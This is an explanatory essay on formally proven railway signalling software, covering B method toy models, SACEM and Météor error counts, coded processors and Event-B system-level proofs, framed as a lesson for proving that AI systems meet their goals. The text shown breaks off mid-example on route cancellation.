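# Specification errors in formally proven railway software, and what they imply for proving that AI systems meet their goals

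## What does it mean to prove that railway software is correct?

Since the 1980s, railway engineers have used mathematical proof on the software that keeps trains from colliding, derailing or running too fast. Their main tool is the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial devised. Engineers write a specification of what a program must do in set theory and logic, then turn it into code in steps, proving each one. The first large use was Météor, the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reported that Alstom's Urbalis 400, just one product line with B software in it, equipped more than 100 metros.

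A proof that railway software is correct shows that the program satisfies its specification, the precise statement of what the system must do. If the specification leaves out something that people needed, the program can be proven to satisfy it and still be dangerous. Researchers who hope to prove that AI systems do what people intend face the same gap between what is specified and what is intended, and railways offer several decades of evidence about its effects in practice.

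### What the software guards against

*RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* (Chartier, 2007) sets out the view of RATP, the Paris transport operator. A railway has many hazards, including fire, panic and electrocution. Signalling provides the main protection against collision and derailment. A train can derail because a switch moves under it or because it is going too fast, and a train that is going too fast may also hit the one ahead. Chartier's main safety measure is to stop all trains and cut the traction power. Signalling engineers have an advantage here, because an aircraft has no equivalent measure.

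The interlocking is one of two kinds of equipment that share this work. It locks switches and signals so that nobody can set conflicting routes. According to *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026), it locks every movable part of a route into position, then shows a proceed signal, and releases each section once the train has passed. For proofs about interlockings, RATP broke its two feared events down into 17 more exact properties. One is that a switch must not move if a train is moving towards it and the signal is green.

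The other kind controls the speed of trains and the distance between them. Many metros now use communications-based train control (CBTC), in which trains report their positions by radio and receive limits they may not pass. Dollé (2007), an engineer at Siemens Transportation Systems, explained in the magazine *Le Rail* how Siemens divides the task. Each train calculates its own position. A trackside computer keeps a map of its stretch of line and assigns each train a limit, which is the rear of the train in front. The on-board computer calculates a speed profile that lets the train stop before that limit, and it triggers the emergency brake if the train goes too fast. To do this, it must track the train's location on a branching network and account for how the slopes ahead will lengthen or shorten its braking distance.

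### From intention to running machine

Nobody can prove anything about an intention until someone has written it down. People want trains not to collide. Railway engineers turn this into requirements in ordinary language, and software engineers rewrite those requirements as an abstract B model. They develop that into a concrete model, which tools translate into a programming language, and a compiler then produces what the computer runs. Dollé listed how Siemens checks these steps, starting from the written requirements. The table adds the earlier step, from what people want to the written requirements.

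| Link | How engineers check it | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to requirements in ordinary language | Experts read and discuss the text | Human judgement |
| Requirements to abstract B model | Engineers reread the model against the text and run functional tests | Human judgement and testing |
| Abstract model to concrete model | Engineers and tools prove that each step preserves the properties of the one before | Proof |
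| Concrete model to Ada code | Two independent translators produce the code | Redundancy |
| Ada code to running machine | A coded processor checks the computation in every cycle | Run-time check |

Engineers must also prove that the abstract model itself keeps the properties written into it. Where proof applies, it is far stronger than testing because it covers a whole range of inputs at once, and Siemens stopped unit testing altogether because of it. But people still have to check by reading that the abstract model matches the written requirements. Chartier complained that ordinary software specifications are ambiguous, hard to read, incoherent and incomplete.

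Checking the specifications against the requirements can also take a lot of reading. In a typical on-board program that Lecomte and colleagues describe, the module specifications run to 50,000 lines and the implementations to 45,000. Nobody has to compare all the specification text with the requirements, because much of it describes internal modules, which are proven consistent with the levels above them. On New York's Canarsie line, according to Dollé, the safety team had to analyse less than half of a model of nearly 270,000 lines.

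### A model with two trains

In B, a specification takes the form of a machine. ClearSy's *B Language Reference Manual* gives its ingredients: data, properties that the data must always have, and operations that change the data. The properties make up the invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the model can reach. An operation may have a precondition, which whoever calls the operation has to make sure of first. For each operation the tool generates a proof obligation, also called a lemma, and the machine counts as correct only when every obligation has a proof. The rule for an operation with precondition P, which changes the data by a substitution S, is

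I ∧ P ⇒ [S] I

In words: if the invariant I and the precondition P hold beforehand, then I still holds after the change.

The following machine is a toy example made up for this explanation. The line consists of blocks, and a train needs permission to enter one. The variable *occ* is the set of occupied blocks, and *hold* is a set of pairs, each linking a train to a block it may enter.

```
MACHINE permissions
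SETS TRAINS; BLOCKS
VARIABLES occ, hold
INVARIANT
    occ ⊆ BLOCKS ∧
    hold ∈ TRAINS ↔ BLOCKS ∧
    ran(hold) ∩ occ = ∅
INITIALISATION
    occ := ∅ || hold := ∅
OPERATIONS
    grant(t, b) =
        PRE t ∈ TRAINS ∧ b ∈ BLOCKS ∧ b ∉ occ
        THEN hold := hold ∪ {t ↦ b}
        END ;
    enter(t, b) =
        PRE t ∈ TRAINS ∧ b ∈ BLOCKS ∧ t ↦ b ∈ hold
        THEN occ := occ ∪ {b} || hold := hold ⩥ {b}
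        END
END
```

The expression ran(hold) stands for the blocks that some train holds, so the last line of the invariant means that no held block is occupied. Granting a block requires that it be unoccupied. When a train enters block b, the operation marks b as occupied and, at the same moment, removes from *hold* every pair that ends in b, which withdraws all permissions for it. (A full model would need an operation for leaving a block as well. Taking a block out of *occ* cannot break this invariant, so the toy does without.)

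The starting state satisfies the invariant, because no train holds anything. For *grant*, the obligation is

ran(hold) ∩ occ = ∅ ∧ b ∉ occ ⇒ ran(hold ∪ {t ↦ b}) ∩ occ = ∅

The operation adds at most one block to the held blocks, namely b, and the precondition guarantees that b is free. So the obligation holds. For *enter*, it is

ran(hold) ∩ occ = ∅ ∧ t ↦ b ∈ hold ⇒ ran(hold ⩥ {b}) ∩ (occ ∪ {b}) = ∅

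The blocks that remain held were free before, and b is no longer among them, so this holds too. A tool would report the machine as fully proved.

Suppose two tracks merge at block 7 and a train is approaching on each. Train 1 requests block 7, which is free, and gets it. Train 2 then requests block 7. The block is still free because train 1 has not arrived, so the precondition is true and train 2 gets it too. *hold* now contains both pairs, and the invariant is still true because no held block is occupied, even though both trains have permission to enter block 7.

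In the model, the danger disappears when train 1 enters, because the operation withdraws train 2's permission in the same instant and the precondition of *enter* no longer holds for train 2. But a train travelling at 60 kilometres an hour and braking at one metre per second squared needs about 140 metres to stop. If train 2 is 50 metres from the junction, it will enter anyway. The precondition does not prevent this. According to ClearSy's manual, the result of an operation is guaranteed only if its precondition is true when the operation is called, and Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, stress that the caller must check this. Here the caller is a moving train, and nobody wrote down the assumption that it can always obey a withdrawal at once. An assumption is a condition about equipment, data, people or physics that a proof takes as given.

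The repair starts with the property that people had in mind all along, that at most one train holds each block:

∀ t₁, t₂, b · (t₁ ↦ b ∈ hold ∧ t₂ ↦ b ∈ hold ⇒ t₁ = t₂)

With this line in the invariant, the proof of *grant* fails because it requires showing that no other train already holds b, and the precondition contains nothing about other trains. Tracing the failure leads to the state with two trains and block 7. Strengthening the precondition from b ∉ occ to b ∉ occ ∪ ran(hold) fixes this because b then has no holder before the grant and exactly one after it. *enter* needs no change, since removing pairs cannot create a second holder.

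The mathematics worked once someone supplied the right statement to prove. Nothing in the original machine showed that this statement was missing, even though the machine had been fully proved.

The repaired machine still has a defect. It withdraws a permission only when the train enters the block, so if train 1 breaks down before the junction, block 7 stays reserved for it and no other train can use it. This doesn't violate the safety property, because a safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, and a railway on which no train moves satisfies most such statements. The defect violates a functional property, a statement that the system does its job. Jaeger and Hardin recall a well-known case from Abrial's book on B, a database of individuals in which every new person must have a father and a mother already recorded. Because the database starts empty, no one can ever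 be added to it.

### What refinement preserves

A computer does not store mathematical relations, so engineers replace them step by step with data that it does store. Each step, called a refinement, is a proved move from an abstract model to a more concrete one. The last refinement is the implementation, which tools can translate into ordinary code. In a short example from Jaeger and Hardin, the specification keeps a set S of numbers and returns the largest. The refinement keeps only one number, s, and replaces it whenever a larger one arrives. A linking invariant, s = max(S ∪ {0}), relates the two, and the proof shows that no user could observe the refinement doing anything that the specification rules out.

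For the toy railway, a programmer might replace *hold* with a table that has a true-or-false entry for each pair of train and block. The linking invariant is that an entry is true exactly when its pair is in *hold*. Granting a block sets one entry to true, and entering a block sets all of that block's entries to false. If nobody has noticed the missing property, the programmer can refine the flawed machine this way and again prove every proof obligation. Refinement carries mistakes in the abstract model into the program, so the resulting code issues two permissions for block 7, as its specification allows.

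The toy's fault is a specification error: the statement of what the system must do omits or misstates what people needed. An implementation error is a fault in the program, which fails to do what its specification requires. Dollé's article contains a neat specimen of the latter, perhaps on purpose. His requirement is that a train in a forbidden zone must trigger its emergency brake, and his abstract model puts this as

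train position ∩ forbidden zone ≠ ∅ ⇔ emergency brake = TRUE

The refinement represents the train as the interval from a to b, the zone as the interval from c to d, and the test for overlap as a chain of comparisons. That gives eight lemmas, one for each of the seven branches and one for the case in which none applies. In the second branch, the program leaves the brake off when b ≤ c. But if b equals c, the end of the train lies on the first point of the zone, so the two intervals overlap and the specification requires braking. Dollé leaves the proof of this branch as an exercise for the reader, but the lemma is false as printed, so no one can prove it. With b < c in place of b ≤ c, the proof is easy. A tester could try hundreds of positions without trying one where b equals c, but a developer who has to prove all eight lemmas cannot finish without correcting the error.

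Verification means checking that a product meets its specification, which the refinement proofs do. Validation means checking that the product, and the specification itself, meet the real need. Noticing that two trains can hold block 7 is an example of validation. Railway engineers use the words more loosely (Dollé puts rereading, proof and run-time checks under "validation"), but the difference matters because a project can complete verification when it has barely started validation.

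Ordinary precautions may not help much with the toy's error. Siemens writes its functional tests from the requirements in ordinary language, never from the formal model, so that the tests can expose modelling mistakes. But suppose the requirements document contains only the sentence "no train shall receive permission for an occupied block". The flawed machine satisfies that sentence, so a reviewer who compares the two will find no discrepancy, and tests based on the sentence will pass. The mistake was already in the requirements before anyone wrote any B. If the document had also required each block to have one holder, a reviewer would have had a fair chance of noticing that the machine omitted this rule.

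Contradictions are easier to find than omissions, but they can surface late. Jaeger and Hardin wrote a machine whose invariant requires a number v to equal both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every explicit obligation has a proof, and most B tools report "100% proven". B does not require proof that a suitable v exists until the implementation, where the developer must supply an actual value and cannot. Implementation does not expose an incomplete specification in this way, because working programs can satisfy it. Jaeger and Hardin call such specifications insufficient and consider them harder to detect, since the fault lies in the difference between the text and its intended meaning.

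Some requirements are awkward to express in B. Dollé notes that the language has no construct for real-time constraints. Engineers work around this by assuming that the software runs at constant intervals, which the hardware must then guarantee. Ter Beek and colleagues point out that software can malfunction despite a correct proof if the assumptions about its surroundings are wrong or incomplete. Event-B, a successor of B, came into use for reasoning about those surroundings.

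### Compilers and hardware

A proof about a program also doesn't cover errors introduced by a faulty compiler or chip. According to *Refining interfaces* (2009), the generated code satisfies the properties of the abstract model if every check has succeeded and the code generator is correct. Siemens uses its two independent translators to guard against errors in translating B to Ada. For the levels below that, including the compiler and the chip, it uses the coded processor, which a French consortium developed in the 1980s for SACEM, the train-protection system on line A of the Paris regional railway.

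The coded processor stores each safety-critical variable X as two numbers. One, X_F, is the ordinary value. The other, X_C, is a check value:

X_C = −(2^k · X_F mod A) + B_X + D

A and 2^k are fixed constants, each on the order of 10¹⁴ in Siemens's applications. The term that contains them reveals any corruption of the value in memory or in transfer. B_X is a signature that depends on the variable and the operations that produced it, so a wrong operation, or the right operation on the wrong variable, changes the signature. D changes every cycle, which makes it possible to detect data that the computer has failed to refresh.

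The sum B_X + D does not depend on the values that the program handles, so an analysis tool can determine the expected signatures of the outputs from the source code before the train moves. At the end of each cycle, a separate fail-safe device compares the expected signatures with the computed ones. If they differ, it forces all outputs to their restrictive state. Dollé puts the chance that the comparison passes a wrong value at about 10⁻¹⁴, and the rate of dangerous failures for the whole system at less than one per billion hours.

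Compiler faults show up in the same comparison. If the compiler mistranslates the source, the running program produces signatures that the analysis tool did not predict. Siemens can therefore use an ordinary commercial compiler without certifying it. This works only if the compiler and the analysis tool do not share a fault. Dollé defends that assumption by arguing that different people built them. The compiler is a commercial product, and the analysis tool is a special one for the subset of Ada that the coded processor supports.

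All of this protects the steps from source code to output. If the source code grants block 7 twice, the coded processor ensures that the computer does too. Lecomte and colleagues therefore insist that software cannot reach the highest railway safety level by itself, even when it is developed with B. Its developers must also consider how the hardware can fail, and they need a sound specification of the whole system.

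A newer design, described in *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020), does not use the arithmetic. The paper defines "defect-free" software as software that complies with its formal specification and has no programming errors. The two-permission program meets this definition. The designers do not assume that their compilers are free of defects, so two different tool chains turn the same B model into two different binaries, and each of two processors runs both. If the results differ, the board switches off its outputs and does nothing further.

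## What errors were found in the first proven train-control systems?

SACEM, the Paris system for which engineers developed the coded processor, was also France's first railway system whose safety depended on software. RATP and the national railway, SNCF, wanted it because line A was overloaded. Running trains every two minutes instead of every two and a half raised the line's capacity by a quarter and spared them the cost of building another line. SACEM first ran commercially in August 1988, and the two-minute service began in May 1989, according to *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993), which drew on interviews with the system's builders.

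The coded processor could not catch design errors. According to Dollé's article in *Le Rail*, RATP doubted that ordinary testing would catch enough of them either, and it chose to add mathematical proof.

### Proving a finished program

The program already existed, in the language Modula-2, when the proof began. GEC Alsthom, which led the group of suppliers, used a method that the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare had devised. For each procedure in the program, an engineer writes one assertion about the state before it runs and another about the state afterwards:

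{P} S {Q}

In words: if P is true when procedure S starts, then Q is true when it ends. The basic rule concerns assignments, the instructions that give a variable a new value:

{Q[e/x]} x := e {Q}

Q will hold after x is set to e if Q with x replaced by e held before. The engineer works backwards through the procedure, making these substitutions, and then shows that the resulting condition follows from P. GEC Alsthom eventually built a tool to do the substitutions, one procedure at a time.

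The method depends heavily on where the assertions come from. Suppose (the example is invented) that a procedure must set a train's limit to the nearer of two obstacles, at distances a and b, and that the programmer has swapped the branches:

```
IF a < b THEN limit := b ELSE limit := a END
```

An engineer who reads the code to find out what the procedure does may write this post-assertion:

(a < b ⇒ limit = b) ∧ (a ≥ b ⇒ limit = a)

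The proof succeeds because the assertion restates the code, including its mistake. An engineer who starts from the procedure's purpose would write limit ≤ a ∧ limit ≤ b. For the first branch, substitution turns this into b ≤ a ∧ b ≤ b, which is false when a < b, so the proof fails and reveals the mistake.

Craigen and colleagues report that RATP feared SACEM's verifiers would copy the code into the validation, and therefore required a second exercise, in B. The builders now had three sets of proven software and did not know whether these were consistent with one another. Dehbonei and Mejia, both engineers at GEC Alsthom, recall in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (1994) that the certification authorities asked for a check of the post-assertions themselves.

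A team of ten, some of them from RATP and SNCF, wrote a formal specification of the safety-critical modules and refined it downwards without tools. They also worked upwards, abstracting from the existing assertions. Where the two met, the team could compare the assertions that the new specification required with those that engineers had written for the code. Dehbonei and Mejia found the new post-assertions more adequate and more complete, which meant that the first proof, though valid, had in places established too little.

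### What the SACEM proof found

Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, writes that on-site tests of SACEM revealed unsafe behaviour after validation had ended, and that proof then exposed safety-related bugs the test campaigns had missed. Bonvoisin's slides for the same conference report about 20 unsafe scenarios, all corrected before revenue service in 1989. Pelhate (2001), in *B*, an RATP presentation, also reports about 20, which he describes as design or coding errors, and adds that SACEM entered service a year late.

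Other counts differ. Craigen and colleagues' interviewees reported that the respecification had revealed 15 to 20 "differences". *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* (Dmitrieva, 2014) reports 10 unsafe bugs that tests had missed. Perhaps there were about 20 discrepancies, half of them dangerous, but Bonvoisin calls all 20 unsafe. None of these sources lists the errors individually, so nobody can now sort them into specification errors and implementation errors. Pelhate's wording suggests that the errors were in the program, but a "difference" could also be a poor assertion about a sound procedure.

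The date of the corrections is also slightly uncertain. If the first trains ran under SACEM in August 1988, some corrections made "before revenue service in 1989" may have come after the first passengers rode.

RATP's later accounts give the notation as Z, an older specification language that Abrial had also originated. GEC Alsthom's engineers, who did the work and described it only a few years later, name B, so the notation was probably B, in an early form that had no tools yet. The disagreement about size is harder to resolve. Craigen and colleagues give 15,000 lines of Modula-2, of which about 9,000 were safety-critical and verified, whereas Bonvoisin's slides give more than 60,000. The larger figure may include software outside the train-protection function. Twenty errors would mean one in every 450 lines on the smallest count and one in every 3,000 on the largest, so the SACEM figures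 don't provide a reliable error rate for tested software of its day.

RATP's engineers also devised 600 operating scenarios, turned them into a finite-state model, and checked that they had covered every transition. Craigen and colleagues report that this testing revealed many anomalies in the specification, and that the main difficulty was specifying degraded modes, in which the railway keeps running although something has failed. Pierre Chapront of GEC Alsthom, who had decided to use formal methods, told the interviewers that an earlier formal specification would have helped only a little. The technology was so new that the builders did not know what to specify until they were well into the application.

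The SACEM prototype and commercial system together took 315,000 hours of work, and GEC Alsthom put the cost of verification and validation at one and a half times that of design. If that ratio held for the whole project, checking SACEM took about 190,000 hours, or somewhat more than 100 person-years. Proof accounted for 32% of the validation effort and respecification for 22%. Module and functional tests took the other 46%, since the suppliers did not cut back on testing. Despite all this work, they limited formal proof to the main functions, which comprised 132 procedures.

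### Météor, proved from the start

RATP concluded that software should be proven while it is being written instead of afterwards. From 1993 it paid to develop Atelier B, the tool that generates and proves B's lemmas, into an industrial product. It also required Matra Transport International, which supplied Météor and later became part of Siemens, to use B for the train-protection software.

*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes the system from RATP's side. Météor had to handle driverless trains and trains with drivers on the same line. One computer supervised the whole line, others each controlled a section, and every equipped train carried its own. The section computers prevented collisions. They divided the track into virtual blocks, shorter than the stretches that the track's electrical detectors could distinguish. In every cycle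 they worked out which blocks might contain a train, using the detectors, optical barriers, the trains' own position messages and the result of the previous cycle. The software therefore calculated whether a virtual block was occupied, and the result could in principle differ from the real position of a train.

Matra divided the system's functional specification by device, wrote a software requirements document for each device, and developed the programs from these documents in B. The finished model had 1,150 components and about 115,000 lines, and generated 27,800 lemmas. Matra proved all of them, 92% automatically after customising the tool. People had to prove the rest, roughly 2,250 lemmas based on the more exact figure of 8.1% that ter Beek and colleagues give.

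The translation produced 86,000 lines of Ada. Boulanger and Gallardo have 150,000, but they include the data that describe the line.

Matra reported that functional tests, integration tests, on-site tests and early service revealed no bugs after the proof. Lecomte and colleagues, whose company ClearSy maintains Atelier B, have since repeated the claim for the period from October 1998 onwards. With SACEM, RATP had found that on-site tests could still reveal unsafe behaviour after validation.

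Matra defined a software failure as a departure from the software requirements document, and assumed that someone had already validated that document. Under this definition, "no bug" refers only to implementation errors, and finding specification errors is left to whoever validates the requirements.

### RATP's parallel validation

RATP's policy was to validate safety software a second time, independently of the supplier and with different methods. For Météor, the team first read the functional specification and the software requirements, then wrote a critical analysis of each function and a list of properties it should have. Boulanger and Gallardo divide these into properties of right functioning and of wrong functioning. Some properties of right functioning compared the physical state of the line with what the software had calculated, such as the status of the virtual blocks. Others concerned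 what should persist from one cycle to the next. The properties of wrong functioning listed situations that must never arise, such as a train being assigned a target beyond another train.

The engineers then built their own models of the safety functions without using B. Their main tool, ASA+, represents a function as modules that exchange messages and change state, and can simulate the result. To make a model run by itself, they added a model of the surroundings that supplied inputs and reacted to outputs. The equipment was too large for a single model, so they built one for each function and traced the links between functions at the interfaces. They checked their properties on these models before testing anything Matra had produced.

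Next they wrote tests based on the models and their own experience, and ran the tests on a bench that combined the real equipment with a simulator of its environment. RATP took the expected results from its models rather than from the program's own specification. An automatic device compared the recorded results of each test, cycle by cycle, with the ASA+ model's output.

The work yielded 23 models, 30 test books and more than 5,000 tests. It also led to 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, which Boulanger and Gallardo count over "3 versions in 3 different applications". RATP found these during development, while Matra was carrying out its own validation. The suppliers corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before releasing the latest version, so the 110 were caught before service. The reference to safety-critical anomalies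 suggests that some of the 110 were not safety-critical.

### Can both reports be right?

Matra found no bugs after proof, but RATP found 110 anomalies in what appears to be the same software. Boulanger and Gallardo do not describe the anomalies individually, so any explanation of the difference has to be based on how the two organisations worked.

Timing probably explains part of the difference. Matra's claim covers only the period after the proof was complete, whereas RATP tested successive versions during development. Engineers can translate a B model into Ada and run it before all its lemmas are proved, so some of the 110 anomalies may have come from code that Matra had not finished proving. This fits the account of three versions, but Boulanger and Gallardo do not say how far the proof had advanced for each one. The total may also be less alarming than it looks. If there were three versions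 of each of three applications, the average is about 12 anomalies per version, and any that survived from one version to the next may have been counted twice.

The anomalies were probably not in software that Matra had written without B. Some train-control systems do include such software, such as GEC Alsthom's, where Dehbonei and Mejia explain that a small real-time kernel developed by ordinary methods reads the hardware and passes the data to the B program. But Boulanger and Gallardo place their anomalies in the safety-critical software, and Bonvoisin's slides state that B covered 100% of Météor's vital software, though either description could be imprecise. Errors in the track data probably don't account for the 110 anomalies either, because RATP validated the data in a separate phase.

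The two organisations also measured against different things, and the evidence for this difference is better. Matra used the requirements document, while RATP used its own list of safety properties and models built by its engineers. Suppose the toy railway's requirements mentioned only occupied blocks, while RATP's list allowed each block only one holder. Matra would then be correct to report no failure when block 7 was permitted twice, and RATP would be correct to record an anomaly.

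Météor probably had cases of this kind, given RATP's 400 criticisms of the safety of the specifications. Others may have come from the properties that compared the real line with the calculated one. A proof about the software's variables does not establish that a block the software records as free is actually empty.

Still, the yardstick may not explain all 110 anomalies. RATP had the software requirements document when it built its models, so where a model and the program disagreed, the program may have departed from the requirements. That could happen even in fully proven code if an engineer had misread a sentence in the document when writing the abstract B model. Matra would have had to count such an error as a failure if it had been found after the proof. The sources give some support to both timing and yardstick as explanations, but how many anomalies each accounts for is unknown.

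The software used when line 14 opened in 1998 had been checked by more than proof. During development, RATP had also criticised the specifications Matra worked from and tested the resulting programs.

### Roissy, Canarsie and Urbalis 400

Suppliers went on to use B for larger programs. Siemens subcontracted the trackside safety software for the driverless shuttle at Roissy, Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport, to ClearSy, and the first line opened in April 2007. The published figures for its size vary a good deal:

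| Software | Lines of B | Lemmas | Share proved by hand | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Météor | 115,000 | 27,800 | 8.1% | ter Beek and colleagues |
| Roissy | 183,000 | 43,610 | 3.3% | ter Beek and colleagues |
| Roissy, section computers | 256,653 | 62,056 | not given | ClearSy |
| Roissy, alarm computer | 65,722 | 12,811 | not given | ClearSy |
| A typical on-board program | about 101,000 | 23,000 | 17% | Lecomte and colleagues |

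ClearSy's own figures come from *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms*, whose line counts include comments. The comments may explain part of the gap, but they would not add lemmas. The share proved by hand fell from Météor to Roissy, but there is no steady trend, as the last row shows. The on-board program in that row also needed 3,000 extra mathematical rules to help the prover. People had to prove 15% of these rules by hand, and an invalid rule could have led the prover to accept a false lemma.

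Siemens adapted its line 14 approach for New York's Canarsie line, the first full installation of CBTC in the United States, where equipped trains shared the tracks with unequipped ones. Drawing on Siemens's experience, Essamé and Dollé asserted in *B in Large-Scale Projects* (2006) that B cost less than conventional methods over the whole process from specification to validation. Ter Beek and colleagues add that the formal approach reduced the number of errors found late, but they give no numbers. Alstom's Urbalis 400 became the most widely used of these systems, and by 2020, according to Lecomte and colleagues, it covered 1,250 kilometres of line and had a quarter of the world's CBTC market.

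These accounts give figures for size, effort and sales, but nothing comparable to RATP's 400 criticisms and 110 anomalies, so they don't show how many specification errors the later projects had or who caught them. Most of the figures come from the companies that built the systems or sold the tools, which had less reason to count problems than RATP did as a customer.

Procurement law prevented RATP from requiring its suppliers to use B, and some used other design tools and relied on tests. In 2010 RATP began to prove safety properties of finished programs itself, using a method it calls PERF. Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed. RATP had them fixed before the software entered service. This is good evidence that proof finds errors that testing misses, at least in software that its developers had not already proven.

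Dmitrieva also shows how RATP's engineers wrote a formal version of a requirement for line 13's on-board computer that conflicted with the code. The requirement stated that at start-up the train's required direction was with cab A in front. The engineers noted in a comment that the code had cab B in front and that the document on fixed data did not define the value. Their formal version uses cab B, as in the code. Dmitrieva does not say how RATP settled the question or whether it affected safety. But a proof against that formal version would succeed even if cab A had been the right choice. RATP had seen the same danger in SACEM's assertions a quarter of a century earlier.

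### What "no bugs since 1998" measures

Bonvoisin's claim about Météor is easier to check. He wrote in 2016 that the software had never needed modification in 18 years of revenue service. This is evidence about specification errors as well as implementation errors, because RATP would have had to install a new version if anyone had discovered a dangerous specification error in service and judged that only new software could fix it.

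The record is less informative about errors that nobody discovered, or that staff could handle through operating rules or changes to the track data. It also covers only the safety-critical software, so it would not include a needless emergency stop caused by another component.

Eighteen years without a dangerous failure on one line also cannot demonstrate the failure rates that railways require. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/T, the highest rate consistent with such a record at 95% confidence. Eighteen years are about 158,000 hours, so the upper bound is about one failure in 53,000 hours, or one in six years. Dollé gave the target for Siemens's systems as less than one failure in a billion hours. Counting 50 trains separately would improve the bound fiftyfold but still leave it hundreds of times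 too weak. The evidence for such a low rate has to come from the proof, the hardware analysis and the validation of the specification.

Writing software in B from the start doesn't explain the whole record either. SACEM's engineers wrote their program first, proved parts of it afterwards and tested the rest, and Bonvoisin reports no unsafe behaviour from SACEM in 26 years of operation. Both systems had coded processors, and RATP searched both systems' specifications for faults before passengers depended on them.

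## How can a railway be unsafe when its programs are proved?

In *The Big Picture*, Lecomte (2021) credits Météor's success to the effort put into the whole system. He contrasts it with another train-protection program, which engineers had reconstructed from an older wired-logic system. They proved the whole program, but the train could not stop precisely at stations because the software described in the specification could not make it do so.

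That program failed at its job but did not necessarily endanger anyone. Dangerous errors can arise in the same way, and some cannot be traced to a single program. A railway's safety also depends on relays, brakes, rails, radio messages and drivers, and each specification rests on assumptions about the other parts. Suppose the trackside software relies on position reports being at most two seconds old, while the specification of the on-board software allows three. Both suppliers can prove their programs correct against their specifications, yet a train running at 20 metres per second can be 20 metres further along than the trackside software allows for.

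ClearSy's *How to Model System Properties in a Software Formal Model* (2024) lists the specification of the environment and the operating procedure among the things that can go wrong, alongside the program and the hardware. ClearSy's engineers have found that companies on a large project prefer to stay within their own field, even if they must rely on vague assumptions about each other's equipment. Problems in how two companies' equipment works together may then stay hidden until someone connects the parts.

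### Events instead of operations

Event-B gives engineers a way to reason about all these parts together. Abrial published the first paper on it in 1996, according to Leuschel (2021), in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry*. A model still has variables and an invariant, but it has events where B has operations. Each event has a guard G, the condition under which it can occur, and a substitution S that changes the variables. The main proof obligation looks familiar:

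I ∧ G ⇒ [S] I

In a B operation, G is a precondition, which the caller must make true first. An event has no caller, and G is its guard. The event can occur at any moment when G is true, but only then. This suits trains, drivers and failing equipment, which act at the same time as the software and do not wait for it. The chapter *Event-B and Rodin* describes classical B as organised for programs without concurrency.

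The toy railway's *enter* operation required a permission, although a train that is too close to stop will enter without one. Someone modelling the entry as an event has to ask what a moving train can do, so a realistic guard includes distance and speed. With that guard, nobody can prove that two trains never share a block. The notation does not guarantee that the modeller will notice this problem, since a careless modeller can still write a guard that real trains violate.

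ClearSy needed several attempts to find a practical way to use Event-B on large systems. Lecomte and colleagues recall that the company first wrote long descriptive models without refinement, which helped to find ambiguities in documents but did not prove that the systems behaved correctly. A single model of a whole signalling system was verbose and complex, yet still lacked details that the safety argument needed, such as how the on-board computer measures distance. ClearSy now writes many separate models, each a page or two long and covering one piece of the argument.

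### How to build a system-level proof

A system-level proof shows that a whole railway system has a safety property, given stated assumptions about its parts. *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification* (Sabatier and Burdy, 2013) describes how ClearSy builds one. The team starts with the properties it wants to prove, which for a metro are usually that trains cannot collide, derail over an unlocked switch or go too fast.

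Next the engineers work through a scenario that seems to end in a collision and ask the system's designers why it could not happen. The designers normally have an answer, and it contains the property that the proof needs. If they don't have one, the team has found a problem. Experts rarely have such properties ready. They think of their equipment in terms of its relays, messages and functions, and find it much harder to state in general terms what it guarantees.

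The team repeats this until it can explain in ordinary language why the target property always holds. Everything the explanation relies on counts as an assumption, including the laws of physics. Two tests help to identify bad assumptions. The first is whether people can agree, in any scenario, that the assumption is true or that it is false. Sabatier and Burdy give "the house is red" as a sentence that easily fails this test, because it is unclear whether the house includes the roof, or whether dark orange is red. The second is to drop the assumption and look for a realistic accident. If there isn't one, the proof probably doesn't need the assumption.

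The engineers write Event-B models and prove them with Atelier B only after every expert involved has accepted the argument in ordinary language. They use the tool to check an argument they already understand, and the models are small, often under 1,000 lines. Even so, every ordinary-language proof that ClearSy had turned into B by 2016 changed in the process. Usually the engineers discovered a scenario in which an assumption was neither clearly true nor clearly false. Less often they discovered a new way for the system to go wrong.

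Finally, the team translates the assumptions back from B into plain language and collects them in a "book of assumptions". Each entry describes what could happen if the assumption were false and names the people who can confirm it. On the Flushing project, the ordinary-language phase took half the effort, modelling and proof a third, and the documents and proofreading a sixth.

### Cancelling a route

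Sabatier and Burdy illustrate the method with a switch beyond a signal. The signal is green and a train is approaching, but the line operator wants to cancel the route and move the switch. The interlocking first turns the signal red. If the train is far away, it has room to stop, so the interlocking releases the switch at once. If the train is near, the interlocking keeps the switch locked for a fixed time, by the end of which the train has either stopped before the signal or passed it. If it has passed, the track detectors keep the switch locked until the train has gone.

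This sounds convincing, but it leaves open how near is "near" and how long the lock must last. Some invented figures make the problem concrete. The train is running at 20 m/s, the driver takes 2 seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the train by 1 m/s². Its stopping distance and stopping time are

D = 20 · 2 + 20² / (2 · 1) = 240 m

T = 2 + 20 / 1 = 22 s

The driver can see the signal from 300 metres away. The approach zone, in which the interlocking treats a train as near, also begins 300 metres before the signal. The lock lasts 25 seconds.

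Let x be the position of the train's front and F the position of the signal. The target property is

x > F ⇒ the switch is locked

This property is too weak to prove by itself. It is true when a train is one metre before the signal at full speed with the switch released, and a moment later it is false. The proof needs an invariant that takes account of braking. Let r be the furthest point that the train can reach once its driver has responded to the red signal. Then the following must hold:

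the switch is released ⇒ r ≤ F

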